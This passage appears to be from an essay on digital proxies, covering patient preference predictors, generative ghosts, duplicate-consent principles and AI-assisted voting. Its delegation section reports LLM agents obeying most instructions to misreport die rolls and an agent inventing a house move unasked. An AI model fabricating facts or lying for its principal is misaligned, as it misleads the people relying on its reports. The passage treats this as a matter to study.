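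The dilemma is most convincing when the evidence is either explicit or absent, but most people's records are probably somewhere in between. Alice may never have mentioned life support, but she may have written hundreds of messages while nursing her father, and others about giving up climbing after a bad fall. Marchegiani counts attitudes to risk as relevant evidence, so on her view the family should read these messages directly. The family would still have to infer a yes or no from them, and families get such judgments wrong a third of the time. A model might combine many weak clues better or worse than they do, and only testing can show which.

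### The proponents' reply

Earp and colleagues' reply to critics came out a month before Marchegiani's paper but discusses some of the same issues. Starke and Jox had already worried that a fine-tuned model would fall back on the majority view in its original training data. Earp and colleagues answer that this depends on technical choices in the fine-tuning, and quote another researcher's advice, "let's build them and find out".

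They also suggest that a P4 could give reasons for its predictions. It might report that on 6 June 1990 John emailed Jack that he would never want to live like Jack's father, who couldn't communicate after a stroke. That would be useful if the email exists. But Marchegiani explains that no method can currently trace a fine-tuned model's output back to a particular document reliably, so the family would have to look for the email themselves. They could rely on the email if they found it, but should otherwise ignore the reason. A P4 that families could trust would therefore still need something like Marchegiani's retriever.

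Other critics demanded certainty that the prediction matches the patient's wishes, or said the money would be better spent on advance directives. Earp and colleagues reply that no human surrogate offers certainty either, and that decades of campaigning have failed to get most people to write directives. The first reply is clearly right. On advance directives, they also endorse a suggestion that seems better than their original plan. A P4 could draft a directive for someone who is still competent, and it would become her own instruction once she had corrected and approved it.

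Earp and colleagues make a further concession that makes a P4 harder to test. They agree with a critic, Schwan, that it should predict what fits the patient's deeper values, even when she would actually choose something else. If she would have refused a drip because of a morbid fear of needles, the P4 shouldn't count that against giving her one. But the main way to test a predictor is to compare its answers with the choices competent people make in imagined situations, and a P4 that corrects for fear would be designed to disagree with some of those choices. Its designers would also have to decide which fears to correct for. A fear of needles may be an easy case, but a fear of depending on other people is much harder to separate from a person's values.

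### Directive, agent, family or predictor

*Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* (Howard, Rivlin and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 26 people who had made medical decisions for an incapacitated adult within the past three years. Of these, 21 supported using a tool that predicts a patient's preferences if it would make surrogates more accurate. The other five said they wouldn't use one because they went by the patient's best interests. A major theme in the interviews was that surrogates, not the patient's preferences, should determine how decisions get made. Another was the fear that hospitals would use predictors to deny expensive care, or that the tools would be biased against minorities.

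In *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?*, Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues (2025) describe a survey of 1,169 people in which 78.9% said they would want a predictor involved if a car accident left them incapacitated. Those in favor hoped it would help them get the treatment they would want or make things easier for their relatives. Patients and surrogates may therefore welcome the same software but disagree about whose wishes should govern its use, though both groups were judging a tool that had not been built.

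Funer and Hempeler describe a widely accepted order of priority: what the patient said she wanted, then what she would presumably have wanted, then her best interests. They put predictors at the second level, below directives, partly because a prediction is weaker evidence. But they would rank even a perfect predictor below a directive, and they quote the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, who say that directives are "performative, not merely evidentiary". A patient who signs a directive has made a decision, and a prediction can't make that decision for her.

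The same reasoning applies to an agent the patient appointed. If Alice chose her sister knowing that her sister sometimes misjudges what she wants, a machine's greater accuracy is no reason to replace her sister. Alice may have cared more about who would decide than about getting every decision right. Her sister should consider a good prediction but may reject it.

Relatives whom the law selects have a weaker claim because the patient never chose them. Rid and Wendler proposed three possible roles for a predictor here. It could inform the discussion, serve as a weak default that stands unless the surrogate objects, or serve as a strong default that stands unless there is a compelling reason to think it wrong. Others have gone further and suggested that when there is no legally authorised surrogate, a sufficiently good algorithm should have authority instead of the family.

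Only the first role seems justified on present evidence. A strong default would make a grieving family argue against a number they cannot check, and it would do the most harm to patients with unusual views. A weak default might be reasonable for a particular decision, such as resuscitation, once a predictor has repeatedly outperformed relatives on it. When a patient has no family or friends, a tested predictor could also give doctors something better than their own guess.

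A patient can change this order. Shalowitz and colleagues suggested letting people state in their directives whether they would want a surrogate or the predictor to decide. A woman who does not want her brother to have the final say could rank the predictor above him. It would take priority because of her instruction, so an equally accurate predictor would not outrank the brother of a patient who had left no such instruction.

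Substituted judgment doesn't work for people who were never competent. Wilkinson and colleagues discuss Hannah, a 12-year-old with heart failure who refused a transplant, based on a real British case from 2008. The real Hannah later accepted the transplant and said at 18 that she was glad she had changed her mind. A predictor might have forecast this. Wilkinson and colleagues think such predictions can help adults judge a child's best interests, but can't support substituted judgment, because a child has no earlier autonomous wishes to respect. The predictions can also be self-fulfilling, because a child who survives thanks to a transplant can grow up to be glad of it, while one who dies without it can't grow up to regret refusing.

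### The contented patient who once refused treatment

People who develop dementia may have left instructions, while still competent, for a later self whose wishes are very different. The best-known example is Margo, a real woman with Alzheimer's disease whom a medical student, Andrew Firlik, described in 1991. She told him she enjoyed her mystery novels, although her place in the book jumped around from day to day. She loved peanut butter and jelly sandwiches, and Firlik thought she was one of the happiest people he had ever known.

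In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin asked what we should do if Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's, had signed a document years before refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness if she developed the disease. Suppose she now has pneumonia that antibiotics would probably cure.

Dworkin thought that respecting Margo's autonomy would mean withholding life-saving treatment. He distinguished experiential interests, such as enjoying a sandwich, from critical interests, which concern whether a person's life as a whole goes well by her own standards. Margo can still enjoy things, but on his view she can no longer judge her life as a whole, so her last competent judgment stands. If she thought that years of dementia would spoil the life she had made, keeping her alive damages something she cared about, even though she no longer remembers caring about it. Dworkin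 accepted that people might find it unforgivable to let someone die who plainly enjoys her life, but he denied that they could justify treating her by appealing to her autonomy.

The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser replied in 1995 that this gives too little weight to the woman who actually has pneumonia. Margo enjoys her life, and her earlier opinion that such a life would be undignified doesn't make it bad for her now. Dresser also doubted that most people live by the kind of overall plan that critical interests require, since many live day to day. People who sign directives about dementia usually know little about what it will be like. Margo can no longer revoke her directive, as a competent patient could if she found her illness more bearable than she had feared.

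Agnieszka Jaworska later argued that many people with Alzheimer's can still value things, and not merely enjoy them, well after they lose the ability to plan. If she is right, Dworkin's argument applies to fewer patients than he supposed.

Dworkin seems right that Margo's directive doesn't lapse just because she has forgotten it. But a directive should have to meet a high standard before doctors use it to let a happy person die. It should show that the person who wrote it imagined being content and still wanted doctors to withhold treatment, much as Gwen would have had to describe the state of mind she was guarding against. "No treatment if I have dementia" doesn't show this, because the person who wrote it may have been picturing misery.

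A prediction should never be enough to justify withholding treatment from a patient like Margo. If she had signed nothing, and a P4 predicted from her old letters that she would have refused antibiotics, she would have made no decision to honour. Her doctors would be letting her die because of an inference about views she no longer holds.

The designers of a digital twin also can't be neutral between Dworkin and Dresser. If they train it only on what Margo wrote before her illness, it will represent the earlier Margo, but it will increasingly represent the present one if they keep adding her recent conversations. The cut-off date they choose largely determines whether the twin will recommend the antibiotics, even though the choice may look technical.

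### When the principal dies

An agent's authority normally ends when the principal dies. A durable power of attorney continues if the principal loses capacity, but it too ends at death. Suppose Gwen dies at noon and her proxy accepts an offer for her house at one. The house now belongs to her estate, so her executor has to decide whether to sell it. Under the traditional common-law rule, the agent's authority ended at the moment of death, even if nobody had heard the news. The modern American rule protects an agent who acts in good faith before learning of the death.

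That rule assumes the agent will eventually find out. Gwen's proxy might go on answering buyers for months if nobody told it. A vendor could reduce this risk by requiring the principal to confirm regularly that the proxy should continue, and by suspending it if she doesn't.

The rule makes sense because Gwen can correct or dismiss her proxy only while she is alive, when its mistakes mostly harm her. After she dies, its mistakes harm her heirs, and nobody can correct it as she could have. An executor can take over because a court supervises executors and the heirs can sue them.

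In a 2024 paper, Meredith Ringel Morris and Jed Brubaker introduced the term "generative ghosts" for AI agents that represent dead people and produce new material rather than replaying what those people said. They imagine ghosts that talk with grandchildren born after the person died, or that earn money for their families. A person could set up her own ghost before dying, or others could make one afterwards.

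*Persons and their Digital Replicas* (Karpus and Strasser, 2025) describes how Eugenia Kuyda made a ghost of her best friend after he died in a traffic accident. She fed their saved conversations into an AI system, and later founded the company behind the chatbot Replika. Such a ghost may be comforting, but it is based mainly on how the dead person wrote to one friend, and his mother or his employer might not have recognised him in it.

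### Christopher Pelkey in court

In 2021 Gabriel Horcasitas shot and killed Christopher Pelkey, a 37-year-old army veteran, in a road-rage incident. At the sentencing in an Arizona court in 2025, Pelkey's family played an AI-generated video with his face and voice. The figure in the video said it was an AI recreation, then told Horcasitas that in another life the two men could probably have been friends, and that Pelkey believed in forgiveness.

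Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, wrote those words. She has said she wasn't ready to forgive Horcasitas herself but thought her brother would have been. So the statement was ordinary substituted judgment by a relative, and the software supplied only the face and the voice. Arizona gives the families of homicide victims a right to speak at sentencing, so Wales could have told Horcasitas herself that she thought her brother would have forgiven him.

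The face and voice still seem to have made a difference. The judge, Todd Lang, said he loved the video and felt that the forgiveness was genuine. He observed that the family had demanded the maximum sentence, but that he hadn't heard Pelkey ask for it. He appears to have treated the video as evidence of what Pelkey wanted, although its only source was one of the relatives who had made the demand. The video clearly didn't bring about a lenient sentence, since Lang imposed ten and a half years for manslaughter, a year more than the prosecutors had asked for.

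Marchegiani warns that a prediction in the patient's own voice gives a false impression that it reflects the patient's wishes. The risk is the same in a courtroom, and a disclaimer at the start only partly removes it, because listeners learn that the face is artificial but not who chose the words. A court that admits such a video should at least require it to name its author and let the other side question that person. Hardly anyone objects when a stranger attributes kind words to a dead man, but the case would have looked very different if the figure had demanded revenge, even though the evidence for those words would have been no worse.

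### Survival in a replica

A ghost would have a stronger claim to speak for the dead if the dead person in some sense survived in it. Karpus and Strasser defend a version of this idea, starting from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who argued that what matters in survival is psychological connections rather than identity itself. These connections include memories, beliefs and intentions that carry over from one time to another, and he thought they came in degrees.

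Parfit describes a machine that destroys a traveller's body and builds an exact copy elsewhere, which he considered about as good as ordinary survival. Karpus and Strasser imagine that the machine makes mistakes. The change might be small, such as a different favourite ice cream, or drastic, such as turning an astrophysicist into someone who believes that the Earth is flat. For some changes in between, there is no definite answer to whether the same person has arrived. They conclude that continued existence can be a matter of degree, and that a digital replica might be an extension of someone's personhood without being that person.

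Strasser and others fine-tuned a language model, DigiDan, on the work of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Even experts found it difficult to tell its answers to philosophical questions from Dennett's own. If a replica can preserve a person to some degree, DigiDan may have preserved something of how he argued. But it was fine-tuned on his published works, so it contained very little of what he remembered, intended or loved. Dennett regarded such replicas as counterfeits.

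Even if a ghost extended someone's personhood a little, it wouldn't inherit her authority to make decisions. A book can also carry on its author's ideas, but that doesn't give it authority over her property. The account does support giving people control over whether others may make replicas of them, and over the personal data that would go into one. Whether a replica inherits a person's authority is a much harder question when it copies her whole mind.

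### What a ghost may do that a will can't

A will is a fixed text whose author can't have foreseen everything, but a ghost could respond to events after the author's death. Suppose Gwen leaves her money equally to her two nephews, and after she dies one of them falls seriously ill. Her ghost predicts, perhaps correctly, that she would have wanted him to have most of it.

The law already has a way to do this. Gwen could have left the money in trust and let a trustee divide it according to need. The trustee would make decisions that she never made, and might consult her ghost about them. But he would owe duties to both nephews, who could take him to court if he favoured one for a bad reason. If the ghost decided instead, it would have no such duties, and the healthy nephew could hardly cross-examine it about his aunt.

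Suppose Gwen dies, leaving a trustee and a digital proxy of herself. The proxy shouldn't be able to change who inherits what. Only Gwen could change her will, and doing so required her signature and witnesses. If she had expressly told her trustee to consult the proxy, he should give its answers some weight, but less as the years pass and it has to predict her reactions to events increasingly unlike anything she knew.

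A ghost can reasonably do more than a will when nothing it says is binding. It can tell the nephews stories, explain why Gwen left the piano to a neighbour, or answer questions about her recipes, as long as it makes clear which answers come from things she wrote. Even these uses need limits, because a ghost that tells the healthy nephew he was always a disappointment could hurt him badly, and he can never ask the real Gwen whether she thought so.

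Paid work is a harder case. If Gwen had been a columnist, her ghost might write new columns under her name and send the money to her nephews. Readers who know that the ghost wrote them may not mind, but her reputation would depend on opinions she never held, about events after her death. She could consent to that in advance, but if she didn't, the nephews' wish for an income isn't enough to justify it.

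### Who may switch it off

Dennett agreed to DigiDan on condition that no third party would have access to it and that it wouldn't outlive him. When he died in 2024, his colleagues deleted it. An instruction like his should prevail over the family's wishes, even if they want to keep talking to the proxy. The use of his words and personality was his to decide, and carrying out his decision burdens the living relatively little.

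An instruction to keep a ghost running deserves less deference. Courts don't carry out every wish in a will. In 1975 a Missouri court stopped an executor from demolishing a woman's house, although her will ordered it, because demolition would have wasted the estate's money and harmed the neighbours. A ghost that keeps messaging a widower who wants to be left alone harms him more than an empty lot next door would. He should always be able to stop it from contacting him, whatever his wife arranged.

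Stopping the ghost altogether would also affect the couple's daughter, who may still want to talk to it. If it only holds private conversations, each family member can decide whether to talk to it. If it acts in public or handles money, the executor should be able to suspend it at once, because the executor answers for the estate. Most American states already let people use an online service's settings to say who may see their accounts after death, and those settings override a will. A similar setting could let people name who may delete their ghost, and ghosts whose owners name nobody could have an expiry date.

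The vendor should have the least say because it has a financial interest in keeping the ghost going. A daughter who can't bear to lose her mother a second time will probably renew the subscription. The vendor may have to shut a ghost down when nobody pays for the servers, but it should warn the family first.

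## Which decisions a digital proxy may make at all

A proxy of a dead person needs tight limits because that person can no longer correct it. Ines is alive and can correct her proxy whenever she likes, but there may still be decisions she shouldn't hand over to it. She can surely let it move her dentist's appointment. It is less clear whether she can let it apologise to a friend or marry someone on her behalf.

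The philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm have proposed a general test for when people may create and use a digital duplicate, as they call a twin. Danaher set it out on his blog, in Philosophical Disquisitions' *The Ethics of Personalised Digital Duplicates* (2024), under the name "minimally viable permissibility principle". A duplicate is permissible if:

1. the person it copies gives informed consent to its creation and continuing use;
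2. it does at least some good;
3. the people who deal with it know what it is;
4. someone takes appropriate steps to reduce the risk of harm;
5. there is no reason to think that the situation calls for the real person's presence.

The name comes from product development, where a "minimum viable product" is the simplest version worth releasing. Danaher and Nyholm wanted conditions that people with very different moral views could accept. They claim only that meeting all five makes a duplicate acceptable, which doesn't necessarily make it a good idea. A duplicate that fails one might still be acceptable for some other reason.

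Informed consent means that Ines knows who is copying her and why, and can try the duplicate out and veto it before anyone else uses it. She can withdraw her consent later, and a new use needs new consent. Danaher and Nyholm argue that a man needs his boss's permission to make even a private chatbot of her, though he wouldn't need it to throw darts at her picture, because a duplicate takes far more personal data than a picture and is unlikely to stay private. *“Hollow Pursuits” and the Right Not to Be Simulated* adds that people can question an interactive copy, change it and build up a history with it, and the boss may never find out.

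The requirement to do some good is much easier to meet. If Ines likes chatting with her own duplicate in the evening, that is enough. A fraudster's profit doesn't count, because the benefit has to be one that other people could endorse.

### Risks that are hard to contain

Danaher and Nyholm think reducing the risks is the hardest condition to satisfy. A biological copy of a person could do plenty of damage, but it would be in one place at a time, and someone could lock it in a room. They compare a digital duplicate to a music file. Once people could copy songs for free, piracy became almost impossible to stop. They leave open whether better security or a kill switch could make the risk acceptable.

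If nobody can meet this condition, the principle never shows that a duplicate is permissible. It doesn't forbid duplicates either, because it describes only one way for them to be permissible. Danaher and Nyholm partly avoid this problem by treating permissibility as a matter of degree, so a duplicate is easier to justify when its risks are mostly under control.

The comparison with music also fits some proxies better than others. If a twin trained on twenty years of Ines's emails leaked, strangers could question it about her for the rest of her life. A leak of her scheduling bot would reveal her appointments, and an agent stolen from Anthropic's market would have revealed little more than what its principal wanted to buy and sell.

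A thief who copies Ines's proxy can imitate her manner but has no authority to act for her. If her bank accepts instructions only through an account she controls, the copy can't move her money. Her friends are less safe, because they may trust anything that sounds like her. A principal can reduce the danger a good deal by giving a proxy only the data its job needs and keeping passwords elsewhere.

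Danaher and Nyholm think that whoever has most control over a duplicate's effects should normally be responsible for reducing the risks. They think the burden should sometimes fall instead on whoever benefits most or can best bear it, such as an employer that asks its staff to use duplicates.

### A meeting and a diagnosis

A scheduling bot passes the test easily. Suppose Maya's proxy finds a time for a client meeting. She agreed to let it do this, it saves her time, it identifies itself as software, and it can see only her calendar. The client doesn't need to hear from Maya personally to learn when she is free. But if the proxy postpones lunch with an old friend for the fourth time, the friend could reasonably think Maya should have written to him herself.

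Suppose an oncologist's digital twin phones her patient Frank on Friday evening and tells him he has cancer. The diagnosis is correct, the oncologist approved the call, and the twin says at once that it is a twin. Danaher and Nyholm use a similar example to argue for transparency, since a patient will probably take the news more seriously if he thinks his real doctor is speaking. Frank knows he is talking to a twin, so any remaining objection must be to the doctor's absence.

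Frank may still have a claim on her attention. She has treated him for a year and may owe him more than an accurate sentence. Only he can give up that claim, and she can't do it for him just because her week is full. But if he chose in advance to hear from software on Friday rather than wait until Monday for her, she hasn't wronged him.

The doctor may also need to make judgments during the call that she can't make beforehand. If she noticed that Frank had stopped taking anything in, she might leave the survival rates for another day. His agreement helps less here, because he can't know beforehand how he will react. This reason for her to be on the call would weaken if software became as good as she is at noticing such reactions. Twins currently predict individuals too poorly for anyone to assume that hers would do what she would do.

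The software also may not need her face and voice, since a plain program could give Frank the result, answer his questions and book an appointment. Her likeness might comfort him, but only because she earned his trust by being there in person.

### Apologies and vows

A proxy can't apologise for someone who doesn't know they are at fault, even if the recipient agrees to deal with a proxy. Suppose Ines forgets the funeral of her friend Ruth's father. Her proxy notices that Ruth's messages have become curt, works out why, and sends a warm apology before Ines realises anything is wrong. Ruth knows it is software and doesn't mind. She still hasn't had an apology from Ines, because an apology requires the person at fault to acknowledge it, and Ines doesn't know what she did. Ines isn't sorry yet, even if the proxy has predicted perfectly that she would be.

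If Ines remembers the funeral as she boards a plane, feels terrible and tells her proxy to say so, the proxy can deliver her apology much as a letter would. Ruth may think it a feeble way to apologise, but Ines herself felt the regret and decided to express it, which nobody else could do for her.

Some acts can't be done in advance, even in part. Danaher and Nyholm imagine someone who is too busy to talk to his spouse after work and sends a duplicate to chat with her each evening. Much of the value of those conversations is that he is the one listening, and he can't do that before she speaks.

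They accept that the meaning of sending a substitute can change. Paying strangers to mourn at a parent's funeral would seem disrespectful in many places, but it showed respect in ancient Rome and still does in Taiwan. Sending a duplicate to a colleague's retirement party might become a courtesy. People could also become less tolerant of proxies, as many countries have of phones in classrooms. But custom can change only what sending a proxy expresses, and can't make Ines sorry for something she doesn't know she did.

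People have long married by proxy, though marriage vows might seem the clearest case of an act that requires presence. When a friend speaks the vows for an absent soldier, the soldier has already chosen whom to marry, and the friend has authority to marry him only to that person. If the law allowed it, software could speak the vows just as well. Because the soldier can't change his mind at the altar, he should be able to withdraw that authority until the vows are spoken.

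It would be quite different if Ines told her proxy to accept Paul's proposal as long as it thought she would be happy with him, and it then took the vows while she was at work. A vow is a promise about how she will live for decades, and she can't sincerely make it without intending to keep it. The proxy can't form that intention for her, and neither could a friend with the same instruction.

Software could have a smaller role in the decision. Register, Porsdam Mann and colleagues propose simulating how a person's life might unfold under different choices in *Digital Life Models and Transformative Choices*, though they say it is not yet known whether such models are feasible. Ines could consult one about Paul and still decide for herself.

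### Being in more than one place

These cases require a person's own attention and decision, but she doesn't always need her body to give them. Someone who speaks through an eye tracker and a synthetic voice is fully present at her own wedding. The Japanese roboticist Hiroshi Ishiguro, who built a robot that looks like him, hopes people will take part in work, education and medical care through several avatars that transmit their actions and intentions. A student too ill to leave her bed could use one to attend class and answer questions herself.

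A proxy that answers for the student while she sleeps gives her a different benefit by freeing her waking hours. If her illness leaves her two good hours a day, a proxy that deals with forms and appointments lets her spend them with her friends. This is a strong reason not to require personal presence out of habit, since a task that might take a healthy person half an hour could take her most of a day.

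Duplicates could also make expertise less scarce. A professor's duplicate could try to tutor every student at midnight, which she can't do herself. In *Digital Duplicates, Relational Scarcity, and Value*, Voinea, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) imagine a duplicate of Richard Feynman teaching quantum physics around the world, and duplicates of well-known therapists guiding far more people than the therapists could.

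Voinea and colleagues were replying to Danaher and Nyholm's *Digital Duplicates and the Scarcity Problem* (2024), which discusses the common view that a person's life is more valuable because there is only one of her. Danaher and Nyholm thought there was at least a plausible initial case that duplicates threaten this value. The reply extended the discussion to relationships, which are scarce because people have limited time, attention and emotional energy.

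They argue that a duplicate of a person doesn't duplicate her attention. It can give many more people advice, entertainment or a sympathetic reply, which adds to what they call the instrumental value of relationships. But they think a relationship is valuable in itself only if both people experience it. If Ines sends a duplicate to see a close friend, the friend is talking to an imitation, and Ines may not know what the two discussed. So the duplicate neither supplies that kind of value nor directly reduces it, though it could increase it indirectly by giving Ines more time for the people she cares about most.

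Voinea and colleagues even see some value in a duplicate that keeps company with a lonely grandparent in another country between video calls and sends the grandchild a daily summary. They say this might not be ideal but could be better than some alternatives.

This argument seems right about what a duplicate can contribute, but it is less informative about how people will use one. A grandchild who gets a summary every evening may start to call once a month instead of once a week, though each call would be as valuable as ever. According to *Digital Doppelgangers, Moral Deskilling, and the Fragmented Identity*, a Confucian critique, large technology companies have already imagined using such doubles to establish and maintain relationships. The grandparent is the best judge of whether the duplicate adds to the calls or replaces them, so he should be able to turn it down without losing the calls.

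Other critics think the permissibility principle leaves out some harms. Tech Policy Press' *Digital Twins Demand a New Social Contract* describes Miyahara and Shimizu's objection that rare talents lose value when people clone them, and Singh and colleagues' warning that relying on such technology could erode practical wisdom. The objection about talent is weaker if the talented person agreed to the copying. A professor whose duplicate teaches 10,000 students may earn less from private lessons, but she accepted that risk and the students gain. Her colleagues may also lose students without having accepted that risk.

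### An attempt at consensus

In September 2025, experts met in Singapore to discuss what rules digital duplicates should follow. Hurshman, Voinea and colleagues (2025) presented the result in *Beyond Deepfakes* as "an International Ethical Consensus". A journal published the paper the following July as *Ethics of ‘digital duplicates’ or AI simulations of real people* (2026), with the subtitle changed to "towards an international consensus".

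In the paper, Nyholm, Sweeney and 21 co-authors recommend treating duplicates as tools for particular contexts, not as a general-purpose technology. Their two-tier framework rests on harm and proportionality, supported by four values: information permission, transparency, authenticity and appropriate access. How much each value matters can differ between medicine, education, memorials and entertainment. This fits the cases above fairly well, since authenticity matters much more when Ruth is waiting for an apology than when Maya's proxy books a meeting.

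Permission is harder to treat as a matter of degree. A duplicate made without consent fails Danaher and Nyholm's principle, however much good it does. Sebastian Porsdam Mann, another of the 23, was similarly firm in ScienceNews.dk's *Digital doppelgängers may extend lifespan*, saying that people should always have consent before they make a personalised language model. That "always" is compatible with adjustable weights if permission is required everywhere and only the weights of the other values vary. This seems the right reading for a living person who can be asked, because otherwise an entertainment company could argue that permission matters less in its business.

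Sweeney, Earp, Porsdam Mann and Paulius Jurcys share a framework but disagree in their other work. Sweeney argues against avatar proxies, while Earp and Porsdam Mann are working on the P4. Jurcys has questioned the vocabulary. *From AI SIM to AI twinning* (Fenwick, Jurcys and Minssen, 2026) places digital representations of people on a spectrum and argues that this helps show what the systems may become and how to govern them. A system's place on the spectrum matters for consent, because a columnist who agrees to a bot that repeats her published opinions hasn't agreed to one that negotiates her salary.

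### Delegation and dishonesty

Even with everyone's consent, a proxy could make it easier for its principal to cheat. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested this in 13 experiments, described in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. In the simplest task, participants watched ten die rolls on a screen and reported the results, earning one cent for each point they reported. They could lie, and reporting ten sixes would earn them 60 cents.

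The researchers randomly assigned 597 people either to report the rolls themselves or to instruct a simple program to report them in one of three ways.

| Method | What the participant did | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| No delegation | Reported each roll | About 95% |
| Rules | Told the program what to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Training data | Chose an honest, partly dishonest or fully dishonest set of examples | About 50% |
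| Goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

In a second study of 801 people, those in the delegation conditions could choose whether to use the program. About half did, and their honesty rates were almost the same as in the first study. Köbis and colleagues think people's moral reluctance to lie explains the pattern. A participant who cheats by writing rules has to specify that a 1 should become a 6, while one who uses the dial can just set it toward profit and let the program misreport the numbers.

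The 15% figure depends on how the study scored honesty. The dial had seven settings, and only the one at the accuracy end counted as honest, so a participant who set it one notch away counted as a partial cheat. But the main findings also held when the researchers compared the size of the reported rolls, so the scoring didn't create the effect.

In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for human and AI agents. By the writers' own account, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and there was no evidence that people asked machines to cheat more than they asked humans to. The AI agents (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3) obeyed about 95% of the instructions to cheat fully. They obeyed about 60% of such instructions in a tax version of the task, where people declared their earnings and 35% of the declared amount went to the Red Cross.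 Human agents obeyed only about 25% to 40% across the two tasks, even though they lost money by refusing.

Those models are several generations old, and current ones may refuse more often. The results for the dial are less likely to become outdated, because they depend on how people behave when they can avoid spelling out a lie.

None of these agents was a digital twin or acted under a participant's name. Ines might be more careful with a proxy that has her face, because people would trace its lies to her, or she might find it easier to blame the software for misrepresenting her. The researchers also note that their tasks had no social side, such as a chance to collude. Someone who would cheat an experimenter out of a few cents might never lie to a hospital.

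Even so, principals usually give proxies goals, so the results with the dial are relevant. Ines would probably never type "say I have a certificate that I don't have", but she might well type "do whatever it takes to get me interviews" and not ask how the proxy got them. Her proxy could then invent the certificate while meeting every requirement about consent and disclosure. It might do so even without such a hint, since one of Anthropic's agents made up a house move that nobody had asked it to mention.

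So principals shouldn't be able to delegate tasks in which they could gain by lying, such as job applications, tax returns and insurance claims, just by setting a goal. The proxy should ask for the facts and show its principal each factual claim before sending it in her name. Köbis and colleagues also tested warnings to the AI agents, and the most effective was an explicit ban on misreporting, placed at the end of the principal's instructions. Vendors should add such a ban automatically, because principals who hope to gain by lying are unlikely to add one themselves.

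People should also be able to refuse to use a proxy. After trying the task both ways, 74% of the participants in the language studies said they would rather do it themselves next time, including most of those who had cheated. An employer that makes its staff work through proxies would take away that option.

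## Digital proxies as voters

People already vote through proxies, within narrow limits. A British voter who can't get to the polling station can name someone to vote on her behalf, but a proxy may vote for at most four people, no more than two of whom may live in the country. The voter can still vote in person if she arrives before her proxy. Between 2020 and 2023, the US House of Representatives let absent members vote through colleagues. One member could cast votes for up to ten others, but needed exact instructions from each of them for every vote.

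These proxies deliver decisions that the voter has already made. César Hidalgo, who directs the Center for Collective Learning, has proposed software that would also work out the decisions, on far more questions than any voter could follow. He presented this idea, augmented democracy, in a 2018 TED talk. In *Augmented Democracy*, Hidalgo describes a digital twin for each citizen that would use information about her and the text of a bill to predict her vote. She would choose the prediction algorithm from an open marketplace, keep her data in a store she controls, and correct the twin's mistakes.

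### The argument from scarce attention

Hidalgo starts from the premise that citizens don't have the attention to follow hundreds of decisions. Elected representatives spare them that effort but represent them only coarsely, because each citizen has to choose a whole bundle of policies at once. A personal agent could spare citizens the same effort and represent them more precisely.

The first premise has some support. Decide Madrid let residents vote on how to spend public money, including €30 million in one round, but only a few proposals ever got more than a few dozen votes. For more than a decade, Chile's Senador Virtual asked citizens about bills before the senate, but it drew only a few thousand votes per bill. In his talk, transcribed by The Singju Post, Hidalgo concludes that democracy has "a cognitive bandwidth problem" rather than a communication problem. People may also have stayed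 away because they doubted that their votes would matter.

But supervising a twin takes attention too. Ines can easily see that her scheduling bot booked the wrong dentist, but she has to read about a water bill to tell whether her twin voted wrongly on it, and the twin was supposed to save her that reading.

Parties also offer policies in bundles, so a voter who likes one party's health policy and another's tax policy can't have both. But bundling forces representatives to make policies fit together. If twins voted on every bill separately, one majority could approve a new hospital while another rejected every tax that would pay for it. Hidalgo responds that a bill with 30% in favour, 25% against and 45% abstaining would go back for rewriting until it had enough support. Somebody would still have to rewrite it, and he expects professional legislators to write the bills at first.

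### Predicting Brazilians' choices

Researchers can test the third premise. Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo (2024), in *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy*, used data from a website that ran during Brazil's 2022 presidential election. The site showed volunteers two policy proposals at a time, such as investing in clean energy or strengthening subsidised pharmacies, and asked which they preferred. The data covered 267 participants, 67 proposals and 8,719 choices.

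The researchers fine-tuned six language models on the choices of half the participants and tested them on the other half. To predict a person's choices, the models had only demographic facts such as age, education, location and politics. Llama 2 picked the right proposal 77% of the time and GPT-3.5, Mistral and Falcon about 70%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

Gudiño and colleagues also compared the models with a "bundle rule", which predicts that left-wing people will always choose proposals from Lula's programme and conservatives from Bolsonaro's. The models did better in 21 of 24 comparisons. When both proposals came from the same candidate and the rule couldn't predict anything, the models were still right 65% to 77% of the time. This is decent evidence that the bundles are coarse, but weaker evidence for personal agents, because a model that knows only someone's demographics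 is predicting what people like her want. A twin with 70% to 77% accuracy would get 46 to 60 votes wrong on 200 bills.

The results were better for the group as a whole. For each proposal, the researchers calculated how often participants chose it over the alternatives. They then used R², which is 100% when two sets of scores match exactly, to measure how well a small sample reproduced these scores. A sample of 5% of the participants, or about 13 people, reached an R² of roughly 30%. Adding the models' predictions for other participants raised it to about 75%. With a quarter of the participants, the gain was only 7 to 10 percentage points, and the method was mainly useful for samples of less than 30% of the participants.

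All six models were more accurate for liberals and for people with a college education. Some also gave inconsistent answers when the researchers swapped the order of the two proposals. Gudiño and colleagues concluded that language models were not ready for a full system of augmented democracy.

### The right result from the wrong votes

Proxies can get the total right and many individuals wrong, as with the 1,000 nurses and their job offers. In a vote, errors about individuals can decide who wins, but they can also cancel out. Suppose 100 people vote on a bill, 60 for and 40 against, and their proxies get 20 people on each side wrong. The supporters' proxies vote 40 for and 20 against, and the opponents' proxies split 20 to 20. The total is still 60 to 40, but 40 people's votes went to the side they oppose.

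If more accurate proxies misrepresent only 12 people, all of them supporters, the bill fails by 48 votes to 52. These proxies represent 88% of the voters correctly, compared with 60% in the first case, yet they reverse the result.

The direction of the errors matters more as the electorate grows. Suppose a million people vote, 600,000 of them for the bill, and each proxy has an independent 15% chance of being wrong. The expected number of votes in favour is:

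0.85 × 600,000 + 0.15 × 400,000 = 570,000

Chance would typically move this total by only a few hundred votes, so independent errors shrink the majority without overturning it. But if the proxies share a model that tends to misread supporters as opponents, adding more voters doesn't help, because the same error affects all the proxies.

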